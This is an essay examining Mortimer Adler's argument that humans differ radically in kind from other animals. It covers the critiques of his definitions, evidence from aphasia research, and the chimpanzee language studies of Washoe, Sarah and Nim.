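# Mortimer Adler on difference in kind and difference in degree

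## Adler's question and the ways two things can differ

Mortimer Adler (1902–2001) was an American philosopher, known to the public for the Great Books programme he devised with Robert M. Hutchins at the University of Chicago. In 1966 he gave five lectures there, the second series of Britannica Lectures, on how human beings differ from everything else on earth. The lectures became the book *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967). Adler allowed three answers to his question. Humans might differ from other things only in degree, superficially in kind, or radically in kind.

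Adler opened the book with the plot of Vercors's novel *You Shall Know Them* (1953), in which explorers find living ape-men, the "tropis", in New Guinea, and Australian industrialists plan to use them as slaves. To force a ruling on whether the tropis are human, a journalist fathers a child with one of them by artificial insemination, kills the infant and invites the police to charge him with murder. In the first chapter, reprinted as *The Question About Man* (2011), Adler asked his readers to imagine sitting on the court and to say what behaviour would convince them that the tropis are human, or that they are not. The judges cannot apply the law until they have settled that question of fact, and Adler thought the same was true of much of morality.

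### Why ask how humans differ

Philosophers had usually asked what man is, or what the essence of humanity is. Adler thought this wording let them ignore biology and psychology. No sensible scientist would try to answer "What is human nature?", even with plenty of relevant evidence. But saying how humans differ from stones, apes and computers requires comparing them, and biologists and behavioural scientists already make such comparisons in their work. Adler also held that the older question depends on the comparative one, because anyone who states the essence of humanity has already taken a view on what sets humans apart, whether or not he has looked at anything else.

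Adler called the comparative question a mixed question, meaning that scientists and philosophers can answer it only together. Scientists rely on special experience, which they get by deliberate investigation, while philosophers rely on the common experience that everyone has without investigating. Adler regarded the conclusions of both as opinions that experience could overturn. For the question about humans, scientists supply the findings on behaviour, fossils and brains, and philosophers set out the possible answers and work out which findings would support each.

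Adler (1966), in *The continuity of nature, part 1*, the first half of his opening lecture, explained why philosophers had never settled the matter by argument. Common experience seems to favour those who say that humans differ in kind, since people plainly do things that dogs and stones do not. But a materialist can accept this and reply that the difference appears at some critical threshold of material complexity. Whether such a threshold exists is a question of fact that has to be investigated empirically.

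In November 1968, a reviewer for The New York Review of Books doubted that common experience gives philosophers any knowledge of their own, arguing that what people learn without investigating is just common sense. This objection barely weakens the idea of a mixed question, because the philosopher's work here is mostly to sort out concepts, and the reviewer did not object to that.

### Degree and kind

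Two things differ in degree when they share a trait and one has more of it than the other. In *Intellect* (2020), reprinted from a 1990 book, Adler gave the example of two runways of unequal length. Suppose one is 2,000 metres long and the other 3,000. A builder could add a runway of 2,500 metres, then another of 2,750. However close two runways are in length, one of intermediate length is always possible, even if nobody ever builds it.

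Two things differ in kind when one has a trait that the other lacks altogether. For example, a triangle has angles and a circle has none, and vertebrates have backbones that invertebrates lack. One such trait is enough. Adler wrote that finding more does not widen the difference and only makes us surer that it exists. Things that differ in kind may still differ in degree in other respects, so a long list of similarities between people and apes is no argument against a difference in kind.

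Adler held that there are no intermediates between kinds because of the law of excluded middle, the logical rule that either a statement or its denial is true. For example, no figure can be halfway between a triangle and a circle in having angles. A figure with at least one angle belongs with the triangle, and a figure with none belongs with the circle. A polygon with a thousand sides looks very like a circle, but it belongs with the triangle because it has a thousand angles. The rule does not exclude intermediates between the runways, because a runway that is not 3,000 metres long may still be any other length.

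In *The Confusion of the Animalists* (2005), a reissued essay from the 1970s, Adler counted a human trait as a difference in kind only if other animals did not have it even "in the slightest degree". If a single ape had a trace of some supposedly human power, the difference in that power would therefore be one of degree.

Some differences in kind are only apparent. In the lecture, Adler used the example of the colour spectrum, in which each colour runs into the next without a break. Blacking out a few bands makes the remaining colours look like separate kinds, and removing the black bands restores the continuous series. An apparent difference in kind is thus a difference in degree in which intermediates are possible but missing, whereas a real difference in kind has no possible intermediates.

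A real difference in kind may still have a humble explanation. Ice is rigid, water flows, and vapour does neither of the things that let us walk on ice or swim in water. Yet all three consist of the same molecules, moving more or less vigorously. As the motion increases, it passes one critical threshold at which ice melts and another at which water turns to vapour. Judith Economos of the RAND Corporation, who went through Adler's definitions in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), put the pattern in logical symbols. In simplified form, let *m* be the amount of molecular motion and *t* the melting threshold at a given pressure:

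- if *m* is below *t*, the water is rigid;
- if *m* is above *t*, it flows.

The quantity *m* can take any value in between, but rigidity appears or disappears at *t*. Adler called this a superficial difference in kind, meaning a real difference in kind that is fully explained by an underlying difference in degree crossing a critical threshold. Slush consists of bits of ice in water, so it is not a counterexample.

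A radical difference in kind is a real difference in kind that no underlying difference in degree can fully explain. The difference in degree may still matter, as it would if a trait required both a large brain and something else. Economos took "adequate explanation" to mean a sufficient condition, so on his reading the difference is radical if the brain is necessary for the trait but not sufficient to produce it. Adler suggested that in humans the other requirement was something non-physical.

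The definition is negative, which makes it hard to apply. Anyone who calls a difference radical is predicting that no one will ever explain it by an underlying difference in degree. The difference between ice and water was always superficial, but nobody could have explained it by degrees of molecular motion until scientists understood that motion.

### Darwin's species and the human mind

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin explained how species could be distinct even though each descended from earlier forms by small changes. He treated species as "only strongly marked and permanent varieties". In his account, improved varieties supplant the older and intermediate ones, which leaves gaps between the survivors. He also repeated the old maxim that nature makes no leaps.

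Adler read this as a theory of apparent kinds. On his reading, living things seem to differ in kind because the forms between them have died out. If every creature that ever lived could come back, the gaps would close and only differences in degree would remain. He told his audience that, for Darwin, the cause of the origin of species is the extinction of intermediate varieties, which slightly overstates Darwin's view. Darwin wrote elsewhere that extinction had defined the groups of living things but had not made them. If all the extinct forms were restored, nobody could define where one group ended and the next began, but the branches of the family tree would still exist.

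Adler's *The continuity of nature, part 2* explains that later biologists instead attribute the gaps mainly to geographical barriers, which stop two populations from interbreeding until they no longer can. Adler cited the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who concluded that if all organisms bred freely with one another, the separate groups would dissolve into continuous variation. Adler took this to confirm that species of plants and animals are apparent kinds. But he thought the division between plants and animals as a whole might be a real difference in kind, though a superficial one if both descend from a single ancestor.

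Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He found memory, curiosity, imitation and even reason in animals, at least in an early form.

Adler pointed out that Darwin compared living people with living animals, decided that their minds differ only in degree, and used this to support common descent. Darwin could not argue in the other direction, from an established line of descent to the continuity of human and animal minds, because he made no use of the few human fossils then known. Adler thought that Darwin had little choice, because if he had admitted a real difference in kind, he could not have shown with the science of 1871 that it was superficial. By the 1960s biologists had many more fossils, and several of the biologists Adler cited were willing to say that humans differ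 in kind.

Adler imagined that Darwin, if pressed, would fall back on a threshold in the size and complexity of the brain. *The Descent of Man* already contains something close to this reply. Darwin suggested that if abstraction and self-consciousness are peculiar to humans, they may be "the incidental results" of other highly advanced faculties. He did not mention a threshold, but his suggestion would similarly explain a uniquely human power as the result of a higher degree of something that animals also have.

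A superficial difference in kind is compatible with evolution. Adler wrote that such a difference "in no way interrupts the continuity of nature". If the brains in a line of ancestors grow slightly more complex over thousands of generations, no child's brain differs much from its parents'. But if some mental power appears only above a certain level of complexity, later members of the line will eventually have a power that earlier ones lacked altogether. Similarly, a block of ice warms gradually and still melts.

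A radical difference in kind does not fit this account. By definition, no amount of brain complexity is enough to produce the power, so small increases over generations cannot produce it. Something further has to appear in a generation when the one before had none of it, which is the kind of leap that Darwin's maxim excludes. Adler concluded that nature is either a single continuum, which allows for differences in degree and superficial differences in kind, or a hierarchy of radically distinct kinds, each containing its own continuum, and that it cannot be both.

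Immanuel Kant advised investigators to look for both continuity and distinct kinds, without taking either as the whole truth about nature. Adler replied that Kant had overlooked superficial differences, which let distinct kinds exist within a single continuum.

Some defenders of human uniqueness hold that humans can differ in kind from other animals and still have evolved from them. Engelland argues for this in *Heidegger and the Human Difference*, while also arguing that openness to truth cannot be a feature of human biology. Adler would have wanted to know when in the line of descent this openness appeared, and where it came from.

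### Do the definitions hold up?

Economos found that the definition of a radical difference, as it stands, is far too broad, because it makes every individual thing differ radically in kind from every other. For example, if two new pennies come from the same mint, one has the trait of being that very penny and the other lacks it. Nothing could partly have this trait, and no threshold explains the difference. Position in space and time gives the same result, because only one material object can have a given set of coordinates, and an object either has them or doesn't.

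"Being exactly 3,000 metres long" is a trait that one of the runways has and the other lacks, and the law of excluded middle applies to it as strictly as it does to having angles. So the law cannot separate differences in kind from differences in degree until someone has excluded the traits that are really measurements.

Economos also pointed out that a man with one arm differs in kind from a man with two. She did not think this illogical, but it made the notion look weaker than Adler's mathematical examples suggest. An odd number could not be even, whereas the one-armed man might have kept his arm. The traits Adler cared about are more like the arm, because if other animals lack some human power, nothing in the definition of an animal requires them to lack it.

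Her remaining worry was that some differences in kind may depend on the model people use to describe things. A volume of gas has a temperature and a single molecule in it does not. This looks like a difference in kind, but unlike a circle's lack of angles, it arises because physicists define temperature only for collections of molecules.

Economos accepted that restricting which traits count could probably avoid the conclusion that every individual differs radically from every other, but she did not specify a restriction. Counting only general traits, which can be described without mentioning a particular thing, place or time, excludes the examples of the pennies and the coordinates. Because Adler was comparing species, he could also count only powers that are normal for a species, which would exclude the example of the lost arm.

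The molecule is harder to deal with. One could require that the trait be defined for both things being compared, but then someone must decide which concepts apply to which things, and that is a large part of the dispute about animal minds. When a dog fails to show some form of thought, one observer may say that the dog lacks it, and another that the term was made for humans and never applied to dogs. Restricting the traits keeps the scheme from being trivial, but the scheme still depends on how people choose to describe things.

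The reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a similar point. Adler had illustrated his distinction with numbers. No whole number lies between 6 and 7, but another fraction always lies between two fractions, as 9/20 does between 2/5 and 1/2. The reviewer objected that numbers are themselves conceptual and a poor guide to our concepts of actual things. On this view, a difference in kind in nature is just a dissimilarity clear and interesting enough for people to have invented a word for it. The reviewer added that intermediates between humans and animals are easy to imagine, such as dolphins or a lost tribe of Neanderthals with the abilities of a bright four-year-old. If so, the human difference in kind is only apparent.

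Adler has a partial answer to this. A dolphin that talked like a four-year-old would already have speech, the trait Adler uses to distinguish humans, so it would fall on the human side of the line. To show that the difference is only apparent, the reviewer needs a case between no speech and a little speech. Whether such a case is possible depends on whether speech is a single ability or a bundle of abilities that an animal could have in part.

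Adler's scheme also has a gap, which he came close to pointing out. A difference in kind might rest on a physical part that one species has and another lacks. In 1990 Adler mentioned Broca's area, a speech centre that he took to exist only in the human brain, and said he was not prepared to answer whether such anatomical differences make the human difference radical. His definitions seem to imply that they would, if no further difference in degree explained them. But brain tissue is physical, so a difference could be radical in Adler's sense without involving anything non-physical, and without the breach in nature that he associated with radical differences.

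In the same chapter Adler admitted that he could offer no secure example of a radical difference in kind below the human level. He expected someone to find an underlying difference in degree in every case he considered, living or lifeless. He acknowledged that this might disturb his readers, because a radical difference between humans and other animals would then be "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature". His admission makes Economos's objection more awkward for him. He needs to restrict the relevant traits to keep radical differences from being everywhere, but the only candidate he could then offer was the disputed difference between humans and other animals.

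## From propositional speech to conceptual thought

Adler thought that one observable trait, propositional speech, separates humans from all other animals. Propositional speech means using words as names and combining them into sentences that state or ask something. In *Man and brute, part 1*, Adler (1966) reviewed the work of the biologists and psychologists of his day and found none who disputed that only humans have it, though some disagreed about each of tool-making, art and morality.

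Adler wanted to show more than a difference in speech. He argued that speech depends on conceptual thought, the power to form concepts and combine them in judgments, and nobody can observe that power directly. His argument runs as follows:

1. Humans have propositional speech, and no other animal does.
2. Nobody can explain human speech without supposing that speakers have concepts.
3. Psychologists can explain everything other animals do without supposing that they have concepts.
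4. Any creature with concepts would also have propositional speech.
5. Therefore humans have conceptual thought, and other animals totally lack it.

Adler proposed to infer people's mental powers from their observable behavior, as he would for animals, rather than from introspection. Speech qualifies as evidence because it is as observable as the movement of an arm.

### Signals and designators

A signal is a perceived sign that points to something else. Clouds signal rain, smoke signals fire and a blush signals embarrassment. People also invent signals, such as the railway semaphore that warns a driver of an unseen train. In *Language and thought, part 2*, Adler gave them all the same logical form, "if this, then that." How people respond to a signal is not part of its meaning, so clouds mean rain to people whether or not they take an umbrella.

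A designator is a conventional sign, such as a word, that names an object whether or not the object is present. Clouds overhead signal coming rain, whereas the word "cloud" names clouds, including last week's and ones that never existed. Pictures can also be designators. Men enter a lavatory with the figure of a man on the door and women go elsewhere, though both understand the figure in the same way. A word can also serve as a signal. Someone who shouts "Danger!" uses the word like a flashing red light, but this works only because the word already names something.

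Adler took the distinction from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who had contrasted signals with symbols. In *Language and thought, part 1*, Adler (1966) replaced "symbol" with "designator" because writers used "symbol" in so many senses. Psychologists even applied it to the cues that animals learn to respond to, which Adler considered only signals.

### The argument from multiple names

The sound "cloud" has no natural connection with clouds. It starts as a mere noise, acquires a meaning, and may later change or lose it. Adler concluded that a word gets its meaning from a concept, a way of understanding the thing it names, rather than from the thing itself. His example was a single dog, which people can call a dog, a poodle, a mammal or a pet. These words differ in meaning because they apply to different ranges of things. A cat, for example, is a mammal and may be a pet, but it is not a poodle.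 Yet the dog and the speaker's perception of it stay the same whichever word the speaker chooses, so neither can be the source of the different meanings.

The claim about perception is the weak step. Adler himself held that perception can pick out one aspect of a thing and neglect the rest. A speaker might attach "poodle" to a curly coat and "dog" to a more general shape without understanding what dogs are. "Mammal" is harder to explain this way, because whales, bats and poodles have no obvious look in common. "Pet" is also difficult, because it depends on the animal's relation to its owner. So the argument is strongest for words whose use depends on more than perceptible likeness.

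In the mid-1970s Adler moved in this direction himself. He accepted that trained chimpanzees use some signs as designators, but thought they could do so without concepts. So naming a visible dog was no longer enough to prove that the speaker has a concept. He put more weight on names for things nobody can perceive, such as justice and infinity, and on names that people learn from a description. A child who hears that a kindergarten is a place to play with other children can use the word before seeing one.

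### Perceptual abstraction and concepts

A rat that has learned to respond to a triangle will respond to other triangles of different sizes and colours. Adler attributed this to a perceptual abstraction, a disposition to treat similar perceived things alike, which works only while the animal perceives such things. A concept, for Adler, is an acquired disposition to recognise a kind of thing and to understand what that kind is like, even when no instance is present. Someone with the concept of a triangle knows, even without seeing one, that every triangle has three sides and no diagonals.

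In *Intellect*, Adler explained why perceptual abstractions and concepts are easy to confuse. Either can enable sorting triangles from other shapes, so a person and a rat may behave the same way in a sorting experiment. He borrowed an illustration of the difference from the neurologist Karl Lashley. Recognising the letter A in many shapes takes only perceptual abstraction. Recognising that an English sentence and a German one have the same meaning takes more, because the sentences need not look or sound alike.

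Another of his illustrations is weaker. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had described a patient who could describe a glove's appearance well but could not tell that it was a glove until he put it on. Adler called this conceptual blindness and inferred that other animals always have it. But the man recognised the glove by touch, so he still understood what gloves are. He had lost the ability to recognise things by sight, an ability that rats and dogs have.

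Economos had doubts about the definitions themselves. Adler had written that an animal does not exercise its disposition to recognise triangles when no triangle is there. She wondered how it could, since a disposition is by definition exercised when its stimulus is present. Sugar does not dissolve in a dry bowl either, and this is not a limitation of sugar. Adler's remark therefore follows from his definition and adds no new information about animals. The factual question is whether they have any dispositions besides these.

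Concepts raise the opposite difficulty. No particular stimulus triggers an understanding of what dogs are like, and Economos found the "exercise" of such a disposition "a touch mysterious". She assumed that Adler meant a disposition that needs no special occasion. He could answer that a question is enough, since people can say what dogs are like when asked. But this answer relies on speech and leaves open what would count as exercising a concept in a creature that cannot talk. Economos agreed in the end that people have concepts, though Adler's reasoning did not entirely satisfy her.

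### Ockham's rule and Morgan's

The medieval philosopher William of Ockham is traditionally credited with the rule of parsimony, which forbids positing anything unobserved unless it is needed to explain something. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published a rule against attributing an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. Adler treated Morgan's rule as a special case of Ockham's.

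Adler thought that psychologists should first describe behaviour without any theory. They should then explain animal behaviour with as few factors as possible, ignoring what human behaviour requires, and afterwards explain human behaviour in the same way. He complained that they had instead used the same factors for both. Some credited animals with ideas because they needed ideas to explain people, while others thought conditioned reflexes could explain both. Either way, they had decided whether humans differ from animals in degree or in kind before examining the evidence.

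By Adler's procedure, perception, memory images and perceptual abstractions are enough to explain animal behavior, but explaining human speech also requires concepts. In *Some Questions About Language*, finished in 1974, Adler (2011) held that parsimony allows a theorist to posit unobservable things, even the human mind, provided that the explanation cannot do without them.

Adler's reading of Morgan was common, but Thomas (1998) argued in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* that it was mistaken. Morgan admitted that crediting an animal with reason often seems the simpler explanation, but he denied that simplicity is a test of truth, since an earthquake would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion. He argued from evolution that because higher faculties develop from lower ones, investigators should not assume that a species has reached the higher ones until they have good evidence.

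Adler's procedure survives this correction, because Morgan's rule also requires investigators to try perceptual explanations before conceptual ones. But the correction makes its result look more provisional. Morgan wrote that he denied reason to animals "in no dogmatic spirit", because the evidence so far was insufficient. He also said in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* that associations founded on sense-experience explain a very large share of what animals do. Unlike Adler, he admitted that a small remainder was still unexplained.

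### From no need for concepts to no concepts

Adler ended his third lecture by concluding that animals totally lack conceptual thought. Parsimony gives psychologists no reason to credit animals with concepts, but it does not show that animals lack them. Similarly, if nobody has ever heard a woman speak French, her colleagues have no reason to suppose that she can, but it does not follow that she can't.

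Adler (1966) supplied the missing premise a lecture later, in *Man and machine, part 1*, when he answered the objection that rats seem to grasp what triangles have in common. He replied that if animals understood this, they would have conceptual thought, and if they had conceptual thought, they would also have the power of propositional speech. They have no such speech, so they have no concepts. This argument is valid and does not need parsimony, because if the premise is true, the absence of speech is enough to prove the absence of concepts.

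Adler did little to support the premise. In his own survey, he had found scientists divided on whether language gives rise to concepts or concepts to language. The biologist Bernhard Rensch held that language comes first, in which case no creature could have concepts without it. But if concepts come first, a species might have them before it can speak. Adler's account of naming suggests that concepts do come first, because on that account words get their meanings from concepts.

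In *Man and machine, part 2*, Adler discussed attempts to hold conversations with dolphins. He said that failure would not decisively show that dolphins lack the brain power for speech, because it might result from the difficulty of communicating with another species.

### Thinking without speech

Adler accepted that infants acquire the power of speech only as they grow, so his premise implies that they have no concepts before they acquire it. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) mentions research in which infants make inferences and solve problems before they can talk. This barely weakens the premise, because Adler counted much problem-solving as perceptual thought.

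Deaf children of hearing parents are a harder case for Adler. Some spend years with little or no language because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, this harms many aspects of their thinking and delays some kinds of reasoning. Yet they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes. Adler would have had to count mathematics as conceptual, since nobody can perceive a number. He might have asked whether the gestures these children use at home already serve as names.

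The clearest evidence comes from adults with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes its global form, which affects speaking and understanding and spares only a small set of words. Fedorenko and colleagues cite people with severe aphasia who can still solve mathematical problems, reason logically and understand what someone else believes. In a simple example from The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia who see 123 turn into 321 can work out that 456 should turn into 654. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites three men with large left-hemisphere lesions who had severe trouble with grammar but could still calculate.

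Brain scans of healthy people provide similar evidence. The areas that respond to word meanings and grammar are largely inactive while people do mathematics, reason logically or think about another person's beliefs.

An animal might learn to reverse a row of shapes, but doing algebra and reasoning about other people's beliefs require more than perceptual thought as Adler defined it. Someone who can do both with almost no language has concepts without propositional speech, so the premise is false if it applies to every individual.

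Some patients do less well, and *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) cites a study of impaired reasoning in people with aphasia or language delay. Fedorenko and colleagues expect such cases, because the brain's language areas lie close to areas used in reasoning and a stroke can damage both. A few patients who reason well are therefore better evidence about whether concepts require speech than many who reason poorly.

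A better objection is that these adults had language before they lost it, and may have needed it to form their concepts even if they can now use those concepts without it. *Language may indeed influence thought* cites evidence that verbs such as "think" and "know" help children understand what a belief is. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that teaching a child a word for "same" can help with some reasoning tasks, but doubt that early thinking depends on language. Brain scans show that language and thought are already separate in young children.

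Others give language a larger role in thought. *Language and Thought* (2025) defends a moderate view that language drives human cognitive powers rather than merely reflecting them. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory that language creates thoughts. Even if either view is right, Adler's premise could still be false, because language may greatly extend what people can think without being necessary for having any concepts at all.

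### What Adler could reply

Adler's best defence is to apply the premise to species, so that it becomes the claim that any species whose normal adults have concepts will also have propositional speech. A person with aphasia has lost the means of expressing concepts without losing the concepts, and an infant has yet to acquire those means, but both belong to a species that normally speaks. Fedorenko and colleagues give this claim some support, because they think human language reflects the sophistication of human thought and probably evolved alongside it.

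But once individuals can have concepts without any means of expressing them, Adler needs to explain why a whole species could not. He could say that social animals with concepts would eventually find a way to name things, with gestures if not with their voices. This is plausible, but it makes speech only a likely result of having concepts, so the absence of speech would be evidence, but not proof, that a species lacks them. This weaker claim fits the caution of his last lecture better than the words "totally lack" do. In *The difference it makes, part 1*, Adler (1966) called the human difference in kind a tentative conclusion that later evidence might overturn.

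The British philosopher Peter Geach, whom Adler quoted at length in *Intellect*, offered a way to deny animals concepts without using the premise about speech. Many psychologists say that a dog has the concept of a triangle once it has learned to respond to triangles. Geach thought this was more than a question of word choice, because calling the dog's achievement a concept invites a comparison with people who understand triangles. He thought the comparison was misleading, since experience in training dogs to "recognize" triangles is no guide to teaching geometry.

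On this view, having a concept involves a range of abilities, and sorting shapes is only one. Someone who understands triangles can also count their sides, work out what follows from a change in one angle, and see why a proof fails. People with aphasia may keep many of these abilities when they can no longer talk, so Geach's approach fits them better than a test of speech does. It also explains why a pigeon that learns to pick out photographs containing people need not have the concept of a person. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* uses such pigeons as evidence that "Concepts do not require words", but Adler would have credited the pigeons only with a perceptual abstraction.

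Geach's approach creates a problem for Adler, though. Geach wrote that "the life of brutes lacks so much that is integral to human life", but an animal could lack a great deal and still have some of the abilities that make up a concept. If it had even a few abilities that go beyond sorting, the difference between it and humans would begin to look like one of degree.

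## How Adler judged the evidence from animals

Adler's argument that animals lack concepts depended on what researchers had found animals could do. In the 1960s, the scientists he read disagreed, largely by discipline, about what these findings meant.

### Biologists and psychologists

Most scholars of human evolution believed that humans differ from other animals in kind. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson accepted that humans are animals but thought it a fallacy to conclude that they are only animals. He thought humans have more intelligence and flexibility than other species, but that only humans have speech, a moral sense, self-awareness and a culture that accumulates. Ernst Mayr thought it a tragic mistake to consider man merely an animal. Dobzhansky described human intellect as different in quality as well as quantity, and Julian Huxley held that only humans can think in abstractions.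 In Adler's terms, they were asserting a superficial difference in kind, because nearly all of them attributed the difference to a larger and more complex brain.

Most comparative psychologists, who tested animals and people in laboratories, saw only differences in degree. Adler thought they disagreed with the biologists partly because they compared processes, such as learning and problem-solving, while the biologists compared products, such as tools and institutions. Konrad Lorenz and George Schaller, who studied behaviour outside the laboratory, tended to side with the biologists.

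Adler admitted that the biologists were inconsistent. He had three pages of notes on passages where they seemed to take back what they had written elsewhere, but he skipped them in the lecture to avoid confusing people. The most obvious challenge to the claim that only humans make art came from Australian bowerbirds. Some paint their bowers with fruit pulp or charcoal, and at least one makes a painting tool from a wad of bark. Adler explained that by agreement about propositional speech he meant only that he had found no exception in the literature, and he invited his audience to bring him one. Even this agreement did not settle the dispute, because a psychologist could accept that only humans talk and still explain talking by abilities that animals have to a lesser degree.

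### Tests of memory and sorting

In the delayed-reaction test, which Walter Hunter devised in the 1910s, an experimenter shows an animal a stimulus but lets it respond only after the stimulus has gone. *Comparative behavior of primates* describes such tests on 24 zoo animals, from a lemur to an orang-utan, with delays from zero to more than three minutes. The apes did better than the lemur and the South American monkeys, but all the animals showed some ability to use "representative factors", meaning something in the animal that stands in for the missing stimulus.

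Many psychologists thought that an idea or a concept stood in for the absent stimulus during the delay. Adler agreed that something must stand in for it but thought a memory image was enough, especially as the longest delays lasted only a day or two. This seems right, since an animal can remember where it saw food without understanding what food is. But it does not prove that the animals lack concepts.

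Sorting experiments, like the one with rats and triangles, led to a similar dispute. According to Adler, psychologists argued that concepts are general, that what these animals grasp is general, and that the animals therefore have concepts. This is a fallacy, like arguing that cats are mammals, dogs are mammals, and therefore dogs are cats. The only work he found that avoided it was a 1935 textbook by Norman Maier and Theodore Schneirla.

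Adler also criticised the neurologist Warren McCulloch and his colleague Walter Pitts for calling an essay "How We Know Universals" when its subtitle mentioned only the perception of sights and sounds. Engineers had already built machines that could recognise shapes, so anyone who takes sorting as proof that an animal has concepts would have to say that those machines have them too.

### Apes and the present moment

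Wolfgang Köhler put food out of reach of his chimpanzees on Tenerife and found that they nearly always used objects in their cages to get it. When he set baskets of fruit swinging, the chimpanzees leapt to a ledge in time to meet them, which suggests that they could anticipate where a basket would go. Yet Köhler thought that chimpanzees live mostly in the present, and that this keeps them from even the beginnings of culture. Schaller, who had spent a year or more among gorillas, went further and concluded from their lack of language that they have no concepts and cannot refer to the past or future.

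Adler cited both men in support of his view. But Schaller's opinion is not independent evidence for it, because it rests on the same inference from silence that Adler still had to defend.

A later experiment by Emil Menzel is a better test of whether apes live only in the present. Griffin (1981), in *The Question of Animal Awareness*, describes how Menzel shut several chimpanzees in small cages beside a large enclosure, showed one of them some hidden food, and returned that chimpanzee to its cage. After he released the group, the chimpanzee that had seen the food quickly conveyed its location to the others. Sometimes the chimpanzee seemed to try to keep the others from finding the food. In his 1975 essay, Adler allowed that some animals can deal "to a slight degree" with things they remember or imagine, which could include the hidden food. The result is harder to reconcile with his statement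 in *Intellect* that other animals "live entirely in the present".

### Honeybees

A honeybee that has found food performs a dance that indicates the food's direction and distance. In one passage of the 1975 essay, Adler called it an "egregious error" to compare these dances with human statements, because bees dance by instinct and every member of a species does it in the same way. But a few pages later he wrote that "Honeybees make statements by the dances they perform." The two passages are compatible if a bee can make a statement without choosing to, but then making statements no longer separates humans from other animals.

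Griffin, a zoologist who had helped discover echolocation in bats, thought that scientists exaggerated how rigid bee dances are. For example, when a hive overheats, its foragers switch from nectar to water, and bees in a swarm dance for rival nest sites until they reach agreement. Griffin acknowledged that genes control bee dances much more strongly than human language. Flexibility alone also does not show that bees understand anything. But bees do use the dances to tell each other about places out of sight, so communicating about absent things cannot prove conceptual thought unless bees have concepts.

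### What Adler conceded in 1975

In 1969, the psychologists Allen and Beatrice Gardner first reported on Washoe, a young chimpanzee they were teaching signs from American Sign Language. Washoe learned about 130 signs in four years. In blind tests, she could name pictures that the experimenter could not see. She learned the sign for "open" with doors and later used it to ask people to open boxes, drawers and briefcases.

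Adler's 1975 essay was a reply to Eugene Linden's *Apes, Men, and Language* (1974), which presented such projects as evidence that humans differ from apes only in degree. Besides accepting that chimpanzees can use designators, Adler conceded that they can learn to form declarative sentences and questions. He also acknowledged "inaccuracies and imprecisions" in his 1967 book. He now rested the difference on what he called syntactical speech, and on three things that he thought no chimpanzee had learned:

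- names for things that nobody can perceive;
- names learned from a verbal description;
- grammatical words such as "if" and "not", which speakers need in order to build complete sentences.

In 1966 Adler found no evidence of designators outside human behaviour, but he later accepted that chimpanzees had passed his behavioural test, and he changed it. With both tests, he was looking for behaviour that nobody could explain without concepts. The new test suits that purpose better because naming a visible thing may not require a concept. His 1966 lectures had already mentioned that words can name imperceptible things.

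The scientists Adler surveyed in the 1960s had agreed that only humans have propositional speech as he then described it. But he could not claim their agreement for a narrower trait he specified after the chimpanzee projects began.

Adler said he would be wrong if chimpanzees learned names from descriptions, including names for imperceptible things, and also learned to use grammatical words in complete, correct sentences. He thought another twenty or a hundred years of research might produce such evidence. He also asked his opponents whether wild chimpanzees use anything like names and sentences, and whether a trained chimpanzee can teach another. After an earlier lecture, an astronomer had asked him what he would say to a chimpanzee that stood up and agreed with him. Adler said he would call it a fool or a liar, because its speech would have proved him wrong.

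In *Intellect*, Adler was less open to being proved wrong. He wrote that no chimpanzee had ever learned a name from a description, and he dared to say none ever would.

### Grammatical words and sentences

Three years before Adler's essay, *Teaching Language to an Ape* (Premack and Premack, 1972) described Sarah, a chimpanzee that seemed to use both "if" and "not". Sarah communicated by placing plastic pieces, each standing for a word, on a magnetic board. She knew about 130 words and used them correctly 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

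The trainers taught Sarah "if-then", which was a single piece, by giving her pairs of sentences. One meant that if Sarah took the apple, Mary would give her chocolate, and the other that if she took the banana, Mary would not. In other trials the trainers swapped the fruits. Sarah made many mistakes at first, then learned to choose the fruit that got her the chocolate. She later followed conditional instructions that depended on which colour Mary took, or on which of two coloured cards lay on top.

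This is better evidence that Sarah understood "not" than that she understood "if". In the chocolate trials, she had to notice which sentence contained the negative piece, but "if-then" appeared in both sentences, so she could have ignored it and still chosen correctly. The later instructions required her to connect an event with an action, but the Premacks describe no trials in which she had to distinguish "if-then" from another connective, such as "and". Without such trials, it is hard to tell whether the "if-then" piece meant anything to her.

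Premack and Premack also tested Sarah's understanding of sentence structure with the instruction "Sarah insert apple pail banana dish." She put the apple in the pail and the banana in the dish, and the Premacks concluded that she understood how the words were grouped. But she could have succeeded with the simpler rule of putting each fruit in the container named right after it.

Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, tested the claim about sentences on a much larger record. They raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people who signed to him, and he learned 125 signs. Between his 18th and 35th months, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs. Nim tended to put certain signs in certain positions, and usually put "more" first. Simple position habits did not explain the pattern, and it looked like the beginning of grammar.

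The researchers changed their minds after studying videotapes. In three and a half hours of tape, when Nim signed soon after a teacher, he repeated all or part of what the teacher had signed about 39 per cent of the time. For children at a similar stage, the figure was 18 per cent of all utterances, and it fell to 2 per cent as their sentences grew longer. Nim also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71 per cent of the utterances examined, usually because he had interrupted. The average length of his utterances did not increase over 19 months. His longest utterance had 16 signs, but it mainly repeated that he wanted an orange.

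Terrace and colleagues found a similar pattern in films of Washoe. In the longer film, all 35 of her combinations followed a prompt or a similar utterance from her teacher. In a famous example, Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they thought she may have named the water and then the bird, without combining the two meanings. They also thought Sarah had learned sequences such as "Mary give chocolate Sarah" by rote and could change little except the name of the thing she wanted.

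These findings support Adler on complete sentences. They also suggest that he conceded too much in 1975, when he accepted that chimpanzees form declarative sentences and questions. He might have been able to keep part of the test he had abandoned.

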